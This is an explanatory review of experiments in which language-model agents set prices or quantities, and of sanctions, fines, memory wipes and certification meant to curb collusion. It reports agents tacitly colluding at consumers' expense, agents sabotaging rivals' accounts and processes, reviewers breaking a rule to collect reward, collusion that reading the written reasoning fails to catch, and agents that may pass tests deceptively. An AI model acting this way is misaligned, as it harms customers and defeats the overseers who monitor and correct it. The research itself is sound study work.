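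B's threat is believable because when both firms charge $1.47, neither can do better by changing its own price. But the threat deters only a firm that cares about later rounds. If the price war lasts one round, A should leave its price alone as long as it values the next round's profit at 65% or more of the current round's. If the war never ends, about 40% is enough.

B could also match the cut, which would put A behind after two rounds at $1.66. If B did nothing, A would gain 7.4 every round, and the $1.92 price would last only until A tried a cut.

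### Setting prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in this market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Neither agent knew the demand formula or could send messages. The researchers prompted the agents to seek the highest long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation or price wars.

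The prompt had two alternative endings, each tested in 21 runs. One was an instruction not to "undermine profitability", and the other was a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged 1.69 with the undercutting reminder and were significantly higher with the profitability instruction, which sometimes pushed them above the monopoly level.

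GPT-4 has since been replaced, and in February 2026 the team repeated the profit-warning version with GPT-5.2, which newer models have also replaced. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but the agents captured only 43% of the extra profit. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested two agents on DeepSeek-V3.1, an older model, and found the same effect of wording but lower prices. With the profit warning, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, while with the undercutting reminder the average price was below it.

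More recently, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets of four firms that used the cheapest current models from four providers, with reasoning set to the minimum. The study ran each market for 200 rounds and repeated each combination of models 20 times. With four firms, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows markets in which all four firms used the same model.

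| Model | Share of the extra monopoly profit captured | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 nano | −15% | 2.62 |

GPT-5 nano's score was negative because its agents' prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, not because the agents competed. Prices were also too high in four of the 20 Gemini runs, where they stayed at the opening price of 3.00 and each firm earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although any of them could have earned far more by cutting its price.

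Mixing models didn't reliably restore competition. Firms captured 92% of the extra profit in markets with two Gemini and two Claude firms, but 2% in markets with one firm per model. Gemini opened and settled at the highest prices, but in mixed markets it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it. A regulator that targeted the firm that raised the price could therefore miss the firms that profited most.

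### Setting quantities

In the other standard test, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had agents run two firms that made two products for 50 rounds without communicating. In the main version, one firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival had the reverse costs. The agents saw the previous 15 rounds but not each other's profits.

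With these costs, competing firms would make some of both products, sell them at about 63 and earn about 1,444 each per round. If each firm made only the product it could make more cheaply, it could sell 60 units at 70 and earn 1,800. A firm that then re-entered its rival's market could gain about 200 for one round, but would lose about 356 in every later round if both went back to competing.

In one run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the products completely among themselves. Consumer surplus, the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to about 73% of its competitive level, compared with 67% under a full monopoly. Lin and colleagues tested six models, all now superseded. Many of them divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt customers.

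Some of this specialization is efficient, since each firm makes what it can produce more cheaply. Efficiency can't fully explain it, because GPT-4.1 agents also divided the market when the costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50. Lin and colleagues observed that firms never re-entered a market they had left, and inferred that the agents expected retaliation. But the agents may have just stuck with what was working. Nobody forced a firm to re-enter to see how its rival would respond.

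*Institutional AI* (2026) tested sanctions with GPT-5 Mini, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the same two-firm game as its baseline. According to Lee's summary, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

### Does anyone punish a price cut?

Fish and colleagues looked for signs of punishment. They reset finished GPT-4 runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, so worry about price wars probably kept prices up a little. They also found that agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did.

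An agent lowering its price after a rival does is weak evidence of punishment. A seller that cares only about the current round would also lower its price, because it would otherwise lose too many customers. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) calculated that such a seller would match 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut. When they told agents running on gpt-oss-20b to consider only the current round, they found the same statistical pattern.

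Tran and Yu therefore tested directly whether firms punish price cuts. They copied a running two-firm market, forced one firm in the copy to cut its price by 10% for a single round, and compared the other firm's next moves with those in the original. They counted the high price as enforced only if the rival followed more of the cut than a short-sighted seller would and the cut lost money for the firm that made it.

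They used this test on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, after training it for profit against three kinds of rival:

- **Copies of itself:** the agent learned a fixed markup near the competitive price and ignored its rival's cuts.
- **A rival that copied its last price:** the agent learned to charge about twice its cost. When two such agents met, they earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, but neither responded to a cut, so cutting paid. This happened in all three training runs.
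- **A rival that often undercut it:** the agent again learned to charge about twice its cost, and pairs of these agents could earn almost exactly the same profits. But it also learned to match cuts. In four of nine training runs, this made a 10% cut unprofitable.

The last two kinds of agent could not be told apart by prices and profits alone. Even the matching agents enforced their prices weakly, because price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. None of them learned to start a price war, although one would have earned more against the undercutting rival. They almost never tried one during training, so they had little chance to discover that it was more profitable.

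Most agents that were only prompted, without this training, did not punish price cuts either. The exception among nine pricing agents was GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, which matched cuts in full. Yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. With the same model, Fish and colleagues had found profits 22% above the competitive level, compared with 14% in Tran and Yu's study, but Fish and colleagues' runs were longer and some of Tran and Yu's sessions hadn't settled. Agents that wrote about price wars did not necessarily retaliate, and several open models that did so never retaliated at all.

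These results don't overturn the earlier findings of high prices. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as above-competitive outcomes that learning algorithms reach without human design, and their agents fit that definition. But the earlier studies didn't establish that the agents were enforcing a cartel. Lee's results cast further doubt on this, because after the first 30 rounds, Claude agents cut their prices after only 18% of new undercuts and Gemini agents after 22%. In a four-firm market at the monopoly price, a firm that cut to 1.50 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34, so without punishment, a firm that held its price would forgo a large gain. However, many of the undercuts Lee observed may have been only a cent or two, too small to be worth punishing.

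Customers pay the same high price whether or not the agents punish price cuts, but the remedy may differ. One determined price-cutter could bring down a price that no agent enforces, whereas a cartel that enforces its price would retaliate. Tran and Yu can't say how common enforcement is among frontier agents, because they trained only small models, tested no Claude or Gemini models, and would have missed a strategy that punishes only repeated cuts.

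### Agents that can talk to each other

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximize its own profit. In some versions the agents had a private channel, and in others they could see only a public board of listed prices.

With the private channel, the agents began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". This was explicit collusion, and an investigator could read the agreement. Without the channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too but doesn't report how far the prices were above cost. Sellers of identical goods would also match prices under fierce competition, so the result is hard to interpret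 without that figure.

The sabotage that *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* (Knudsen, 2026) reports alongside price coordination came from a separate experiment with no market, although the headline attributes both to a test of agents' ability to cooperate. Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model the job of rewriting the same software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Over four hours, agents locked one another's accounts, killed competing processes and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Because the agents were fighting over incompatible instructions, the results are weak evidence about whether sellers would fix prices.

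### Whether collusion lasts

If agents have begun to collude, an operator might remove the reward, replace one of them or clear their memories. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested all three, though in a code-checking task rather than a market. Two agents reviewed each other's work under a rule that they could approve it only after seeing the complete log. The logs were always too large for their message channel, so following the rule meant always rejecting the work. But agents earned points for correctly judging whether the work was sound, and approving it usually gained them points. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents approved anyway.

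For each of three models, he saved 15 histories at the point where a pair had done this twice, then continued each history under different conditions. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents broke the rule.

| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
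| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops and one agent is replaced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for replacement are misleading on their own because the remaining agent kept breaking the rule in 56% to 99% of its decisions, depending on the model, even though the newcomer always refused to approve. If the reward continued, the newcomer often joined in. Within five episodes, collusion returned in 15 of 30 GPT-6 Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded in every run, even when both agents were new.

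Deleting only part of the memory, such as the past chat or the agents' private reflections, usually failed. Fixing the cause by letting the agents send complete logs worked much better. They then approved deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

This behavior is collusion only in a loose sense. The agents both tended to break a rule that limited their reward, and neither had to punish the other for this to continue. Cahyono also tried a pricing game and an auction with GPT-6 Luna, but new agents in those markets didn't start out competing, so he couldn't tell persistent collusion from ordinary behavior. Wiping agents' memories could be less effective at lowering high prices for the same reason. In Lee's markets, new Gemini agents always opened at 3.00 and new Claude agents at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price.

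## Fines, warnings and suspensions

Replacing agents or wiping their memories deals with collusion that has already begun. Regulators can also try to make collusion unprofitable by imposing sanctions (warnings, fines or suspensions) when they detect a breach. In one experiment on two-firm markets, enforced sanctions cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a written ban barely helped. That result is less conclusive than it looks, and in another experiment fines had almost no effect.

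### How large a penalty has to be

*Institutional AI* gives a simple condition for deterring a firm that can either compete or collude. Let π_C be its expected profit per round from colluding and π_N its profit from competing. The gain from colluding is Δπ = π_C − π_N. If *p* is the chance of a penalty and *S* is what the penalty costs on average, a colluding firm expects to earn π_C − *pS*. Competing is at least as good when

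*pS* ≥ Δπ

In Lin and colleagues' game, dividing the market raises each firm's profit from about 1,444 to 1,800 per round, a gain of 356. To offset that gain, the penalty must be at least 1,424 if a regulator penalizes one collusive round in four, and at least 7,120 if it penalizes one in twenty. A five-round suspension would be just enough in the second case, since it costs a firm 7,220 in competitive profit.

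Penalizing firms by mistake makes deterrence harder. If competing firms also get the penalty with probability *q*, colluding raises the chance of a penalty by only *p* − *q*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*S* ≥ Δπ. With penalties in 25% of collusive rounds and 10% of competitive ones, the minimum penalty needed to deter collusion rises from 1,424 to about 2,373.

Both versions assume that a firm cares about its average payoff and has some idea of the odds. In the policy game and the climate game, some agents disregarded payoffs they could see.

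### From warning to suspension and back

The experiment in *Institutional AI* used a governance graph, a published list of the statuses a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. Every round, a program called the Oracle used fixed thresholds and no language model to check the firms' output for four patterns: firms changing output in the same direction at once, their outputs staying close together, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specializing in one product. A second program, the Controller, then changed a firm's status if the graph allowed it, and recorded the evidence in a log that could be added to but not edited.

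| Status | Effect on the firm | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | |
| Warning | A public notice, with no cost | Expires after a set time |
| Fined | Loses 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and at least $200 | Clean rounds, or a credit for good conduct |
| Suspended | Produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds | Expires after a set time |

A firm earns a credit after two rounds of a healthier market structure and can use it to lower its fine by one level. This reduction also requires that the market not be too concentrated, but the limit is loose enough that one firm could still make about 77% of a product, compared with 64% under competition.

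These fines can deter a payoff-driven firm if they are frequent enough. The gain of 356 is about 20% of the collusive profit, so a 35% fine deters collusion if it follows at least 57% of collusive rounds, and a 100% fine does so if it follows at least 20%.

Suspending one firm in a two-firm market gives the other a monopoly in both products. The Controller used suspension only 12 times and refused 244 other requests because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough.

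### Sanctions against a written ban

The researchers compared these sanctions with no rule and with a written ban in each agent's prompt. The ban prohibited coordinating output, restricting output to raise prices, and "Specialising on specific products while ceding others to competitors". It came with a warning that the firms' decisions might be monitored, but a firm that broke it faced no consequences.

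They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since replaced, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. Each pair ran 15 times per regime, for 90 runs per regime. A score from 0 to 4 measured how far specialization and concentration exceeded their competitive levels.

| Result | No rule | Written ban | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion (score of 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
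| Strong or severe collusion (3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Severe collusion occurred in 45 runs with no rule, 40 with the ban and 5 with sanctions. The difference between 45 and 40 could easily be due to chance, but the drop to 5 could not. Sanctions lowered the average score in all six configurations, but the ban lowered it from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok agents and raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents.

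### What the score leaves out

The score measures specialization and concentration, which also trigger the fines, so a firm that starts making both products to avoid a fine automatically improves its score. The experiment shows that sanctions changed the conduct they targeted. It does not show that customers paid less, because the score does not include prices.

Prices can be low even when firms divide the market. In the original version of the game, agents often settled on making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms do this with opposite products, customers get 85 units of each at $57.50, which is below the competitive price of about $63. This still qualifies as severe collusion on the scale, because each firm's specialization is about 3.2 times the competitive level and anything above 2.5 times is severe.

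The profits raise the same doubt. Without any rule, the two firms together earned an average of 79,829 over a run. Two competing firms would together earn about 2,889 per round, so they would pass that total in 28 rounds. If the runs lasted 30 rounds or more (the original game lasts 50), firms in the "collusive" baseline earned less on average than competing firms would have. Sanctions reduced the total to 66,815, but the paper doesn't separate the effect of fines from that of lower prices.

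Sanctions were also frequent, with 303 warnings and 427 fines across the 90 runs. At least one firm drew a warning or a fine in 81 of those runs, and the first sanction took effect in about round 5. A penalty that deters perfectly rarely has to be imposed, so many of these agents either learned from being penalized or kept going anyway. Some may have been competing normally, since competitors also tend to change output together when prices move.

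The researchers tried several versions of the fine schedule and kept those that best reduced severe market division. They collected fresh runs for the final comparison, which guards against a lucky result, but they did not tune the written ban in a similar way. They tested only two-firm markets and list larger markets and direct communication as future work.

### Fines or notices?

Firms under sanctions also received a notice every round with their status, their penalty rate and instructions for recovering. The advice included "Diversify across commodities", which the score also rewards. An agent could have followed this advice without considering the fines.

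In round 25, a GPT-5 Mini firm received a notice stating that it was losing 100% of its profits to penalties, but the most recent penalty listed was from round 11.

Separating the two effects would take runs with notices but no fines and runs with fines but no notices, and the paper reports neither. While choosing the rules, the researchers varied how prominent the fines were and the timing and number of credits, but they give no results from those runs.

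In Cahyono's code-checking task, the penalty worked much better on GPT-6 Luna when a message named the violation, which is some evidence that messages matter. The penalty canceled the whole reward for a correct approval, so approving could never score higher than rejecting. Agents that got no message may not have worked out why their scores had dropped.

### A warden that fined too little

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, tested fines in the pricing game that Fish and colleagues used. A language model acted as a "warden" and set each firm's fine based on past prices and profits. The firms and the warden ran on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a small model that newer ones have long since replaced.

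In markets with two firms told to maximize profit, the average price was $1.67 without the warden and $1.64 with it, a difference well within the margin of error. Across six combinations of prompt and market size (two or three firms), the share of the extra monopoly profit that firms captured fell with the warden in three and rose in the other three.

The fines were probably too small. Without the warden, each of the two firms earned about 27.4 per round, or 5.1 more than under competition. The warden took 4.2% of profits, or about 1.2 per round. That average already combines the chance of a fine with its size, so it corresponds to *pS*, and it is less than a quarter of the gain. The warden was following its prompt, which included instructions to "fine the firms as little as possible" and to leave their profitability almost untouched.

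| | *Institutional AI* | Warden experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What firms choose | Quantities of two products | One price |
| Detector | Fixed thresholds | A small language model's judgment |
| Fines | 35% to 100% of a round's profit | About 3% to 5% of profit on average |
| What firms learn | Status, penalty rate and advice every round | No mention of the warden in the printed prompts |
| Measure of success | Market structure | Prices and profits |

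Any of these differences could explain why one experiment worked and the other didn't. The size of the fines is the most obvious candidate. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes simpler pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error, whose collusion falls sharply as the penalty rises and nearly disappears when it is large. But the experiments also measured success differently, and the warden might have scored better on a measure its fines directly targeted.

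### When a written ban works

*Institutional AI* concludes that written prohibitions "do not reliably bind under optimisation pressure". The position paper's own tests show that this depends on the model. When the small DeepSeek model was told to maximize profit but avoid collusion, the average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90 while profits fell. Adding a definition of a cartel raised the price to $2.07, above the monopoly level. With the same ban, the price for GPT-5.4, a much stronger model though no longer the latest, fell from $1.55 to the competitive price of $1.47.

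Warnings of government monitoring had no dependable effect on the small model. When the prompt hinted at collusion, a warning that the model's thoughts were being monitored even raised the share of extra monopoly profit from 32% to 62%.

An effective ban helps only if firms include it in their agents' prompts. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that firms may have no reason to do so and that a regulator may be unable to verify that they have. A firm that profits from high prices could leave the ban out, and its competitors would have no way to tell.

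### Fixed fines and growing damages

How a penalty changes with the price can matter as much as its average size. In a 2005 model of cartels by the economist Joseph Harrington, damages that grow with the overcharge reduce the price a cartel eventually settles on, while a fixed fine doesn't affect it.

The two-firm pricing game shows why. Suppose each colluding firm faces either a fixed fine that costs it 5 per round on average or damages that cost it 70% of the overcharge on average. The overcharge is the number of units sold times the amount by which the price exceeds $1.47.

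| Price both firms charge | Gain over competing | Left after fixed fine | Overcharge | Left after damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.66 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| $1.92 | 11.5 | 6.5 | 16.4 | 0.0 |

Colluding firms are still better off charging $1.92 than $1.66 under the fixed fine, but damages make $1.66 the more profitable price. A fixed fine above 11.5 would make collusion unprofitable at both prices, but a smaller one gives firms that collude anyway no reason to charge less.

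Garra tested growing damages on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents but didn't test fixed fines, so the comparison between the two remains theoretical. His regulator kept a running total of each firm's recent overcharges. Every round, it multiplied that total by a detection probability and deducted the result from the firm's profit. The probability rose with the average price over the last 25 rounds. The agents saw only their reduced profits, not the rule.

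He also tried a written warning that a regulator was watching, and a third seller that set random prices around $1.47. The table shows the results of seven runs per condition, using the prompt that produced the highest prices.

| Intervention | Average price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 7 of 7 |
| Written warning | $1.58 | 6 of 7 |
| Growing damages | $1.51 | 3 of 7 |
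| Random third seller | $1.33 | 0 of 7 |

Damages brought prices close to the competitive level, but with only seven runs the difference between damages and the warning could be chance. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but it is a much bigger intervention than a fine. Prices then fell below $1.39, the competitive price with three sellers, so the agents were giving up profit.

By the last 50 rounds, Garra's regulator was taking only about 4.7% of profits, close to the 4.2% that the warden took. A low average can therefore mean that a penalty is too weak or that it has already worked. Telling the two apart requires knowing what a firm would pay if it charged more. Under Garra's formula, two firms that stayed at the monopoly price would eventually lose about 16 each per round, more than the 11.5 they gain by colluding.

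The formula doesn't fully explain his result. At $1.64, it would take about 6% of profits, not much more than the warden took at that price. Two perfectly coordinated firms would have done best at about $1.65, but the agents settled well below that. They may have cut prices because profits fell without any explanation. DeepSeek-V3.1 is also a far more capable model than the warden's.

A search of the agents' plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" found no clear sign that they had noticed the regulator. This is some evidence that a penalty can work without a notice, although Cahyono's unexplained penalty did little. The regulator had the great advantage of knowing the competitive price exactly. A real regulator would have to estimate it, and if the estimate were too low, it would penalize firms for competing.

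### Sanctions in a larger market

Sanctions can also target agents that break their promises. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared eight sets of rules in a barter market of 18 agents. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have replaced. Each agent could make one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two. An agent that received a trade offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing.

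The market ran for 200 rounds. After round 50, the researchers began adding saboteurs that cheated on every trade, until there were 16. The table shows the total benefit to the average honest agent.

| Rule | How it works | First 50 rounds, no saboteurs | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | If both sides hand a trade to a neutral program, neither can cheat | 359 | 1,556 |
| Choosing partners | Agents cut links to cheats and request new ones | 339 | 1,352 |
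| Governance graph | Warnings, then fines of 2, 4 or 6 points, then a three-round suspension | 318 | 1,288 |
| None | Agents can only talk | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A party that breaks a signed contract pays 6 points | 271 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees each agent's record | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | An agent pays 1 point to accuse another, which pays 5 if guilty | 206 | 852 |
| Self-funded sanctions | An agent spends 1 point to take 3 from another | 189 | 685 |

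The governance graph beat having no rule by only 7%, a difference that chance could produce, since each rule was run only once. When Ng and Shen later replaced the simple saboteurs with language models told to do harm, their first attempt raised the honest agents' benefit under mediation by 14%. They suggest that the clumsy saboteurs provided extra trade, but the increase could also mean that results vary a lot from run to run.

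The simple saboteurs also put fines at a disadvantage because they cheated no matter how large the fine was. Only a suspension could temporarily stop them. Mediation worked because it removed the opportunity to cheat. Even the most damaging of six versions of the language-model saboteurs reduced the honest agents' benefit by only 13.3%. The language-model saboteurs cited real trades and then made accusations about motives that nobody could check.

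Mediation would do little to prevent tacit collusion, however. Sellers that keep prices high still deliver everything they promise, so a neutral program would carry out their trades at the high price.

### When agents pay for punishment themselves

Without a regulator, agents have to punish each other. This creates a second problem, because everyone benefits when a cheater is punished but only the punisher bears the burden. Each agent therefore has an incentive to leave the punishing to others.

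Ng and Shen give this as the reason self-funded sanctions came last, but it can't be the whole explanation. If agents had left the punishing to others and nobody had done it, the market should have performed about as well as one with no rule. But the agents gained only 189 points in the first 50 rounds, before any saboteur had arrived, compared with 318 with no rule. They may have punished each other too much or traded less to avoid being punished. The paper doesn't report the number of sanctions, which would help to settle this.

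In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a 15-round game with seven agents. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The pool grew by 60%, and its members shared it equally. With all seven in one pool, a contributed token returned only about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it, so a selfish agent would contribute nothing.

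Agents could choose between a pool with sanctions and one without. Members of the first could use a further 20 tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the other agent one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away. Each agent would end a round with 52 tokens if all contributed fully and none punished, or 40 if none contributed.

Each of the five versions of OpenAI's reasoning models contributed less than any of the four ordinary models. Newer models have replaced all of them. The table shows some of the results.

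| Model | Type | Average contribution | Average payoff | Punishment per unit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 39.8 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o agents almost never used punishment, so it doesn't seem to explain why the ordinary models cooperated. People in an earlier version of the game contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished 1.66 times as much as they rewarded.

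Punishment can also cost more than it brings in. At high effort, o3-mini agents contributed enough to end each round with about 47.5 tokens, but they averaged 37.0, which is less than they would have had if nobody had contributed. Each token spent on punishment destroys four in total, so punishment probably accounts for most of the shortfall.

More reasoning did not always reduce contributions. With o3-mini, they rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 12.6 at high effort. The prompts also gave the agents no explicit goal, and the climate game showed that a single sentence about the goal can change a lot. It also isn't clear that reasoning makes agents punish more, since Tran and Yu cite work by Li and Shirado (2025) in which agents punished less when they reasoned.

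### Knowing whom to punish

In all these experiments, the software can identify which agent made each choice. Sanctions in a real market would first require a way to identify the agent responsible. If a firm can replace its suspended agent with a new one under another name, the suspension costs it only the price of a new account. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes other sanctions that need a stable identity, such as giving agents with poor records a smaller chance of winning valuable deals.

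In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues proposed some of the missing infrastructure. According to *Institutional AI*, they argue that safe "virtual agent economies" need unforgeable cryptographic identities, activity records that nobody can alter, and contracts written as programs that check whether agents keep to their tasks. Such an identity proves which key signed an order but not which company controls the key. To collect a fine, a regulator would also need to link each key to a legally responsible person or firm.

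Blame can be hard to assign even with perfect identification. Dividing a market takes two firms, but when one GPT-5 Mini firm was notified that it was losing all its profits, the notice listed the other firm as "Clear". The second firm may have diversified by then, or the thresholds may have flagged only one side of the same arrangement.

The enforcer also needs oversight. The governance graph helps because the published rules limit what the Controller can do, and anyone with the log can check each fine against the rule behind it. But someone still has to choose the thresholds and hear appeals. A platform that earns a commission on sales is a doubtful choice for this role because it may also gain from high prices.

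An agent's written reasoning may not reveal whether it is colluding. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, researchers used a technique called steering to change the small DeepSeek model's internal activity while it reasoned. This moved the average price from $1.49 to $1.77. But when the same model judged the written reasoning, it put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout. Seven different judge models also failed to track the change.

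The position paper therefore proposes that regulators judge agents by what they do. Reasoning agents would need a certificate before they could make market decisions, and the firm would have to show that its agent competes. Secret tests that change often would measure the agent's prices and profits against a range of opponents, including known colluders. The agent would also have to set sensible prices, because an agent that sets absurdly high prices, like a competitive one, earns no collusive profit. Changing the prompt or retraining the model would void the certificate.

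Critics might say that this holds machines to a stricter standard than people, whose tacit collusion is largely legal. The paper argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it hard to sustain without talking, and that agents may not have this difficulty. This is a fair argument if agents collude reliably, but the paper's evidence comes mostly from one small model, and GPT-5.4 competed when told to. That weakens the case for presuming that every reasoning agent colludes. There is still a case for testing, since GPT-5.4's owner could use a test to show that it competes when told to.

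Certifying one agent may not protect a market, since the researchers found no clear effect on prices or profits when they steered only one of three agents. An agent might also recognize the test and compete only during it, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions during inspections. The paper suggests looking for signs of this in the model's internal activity, which would require developers to give inspectors access to the model itself.
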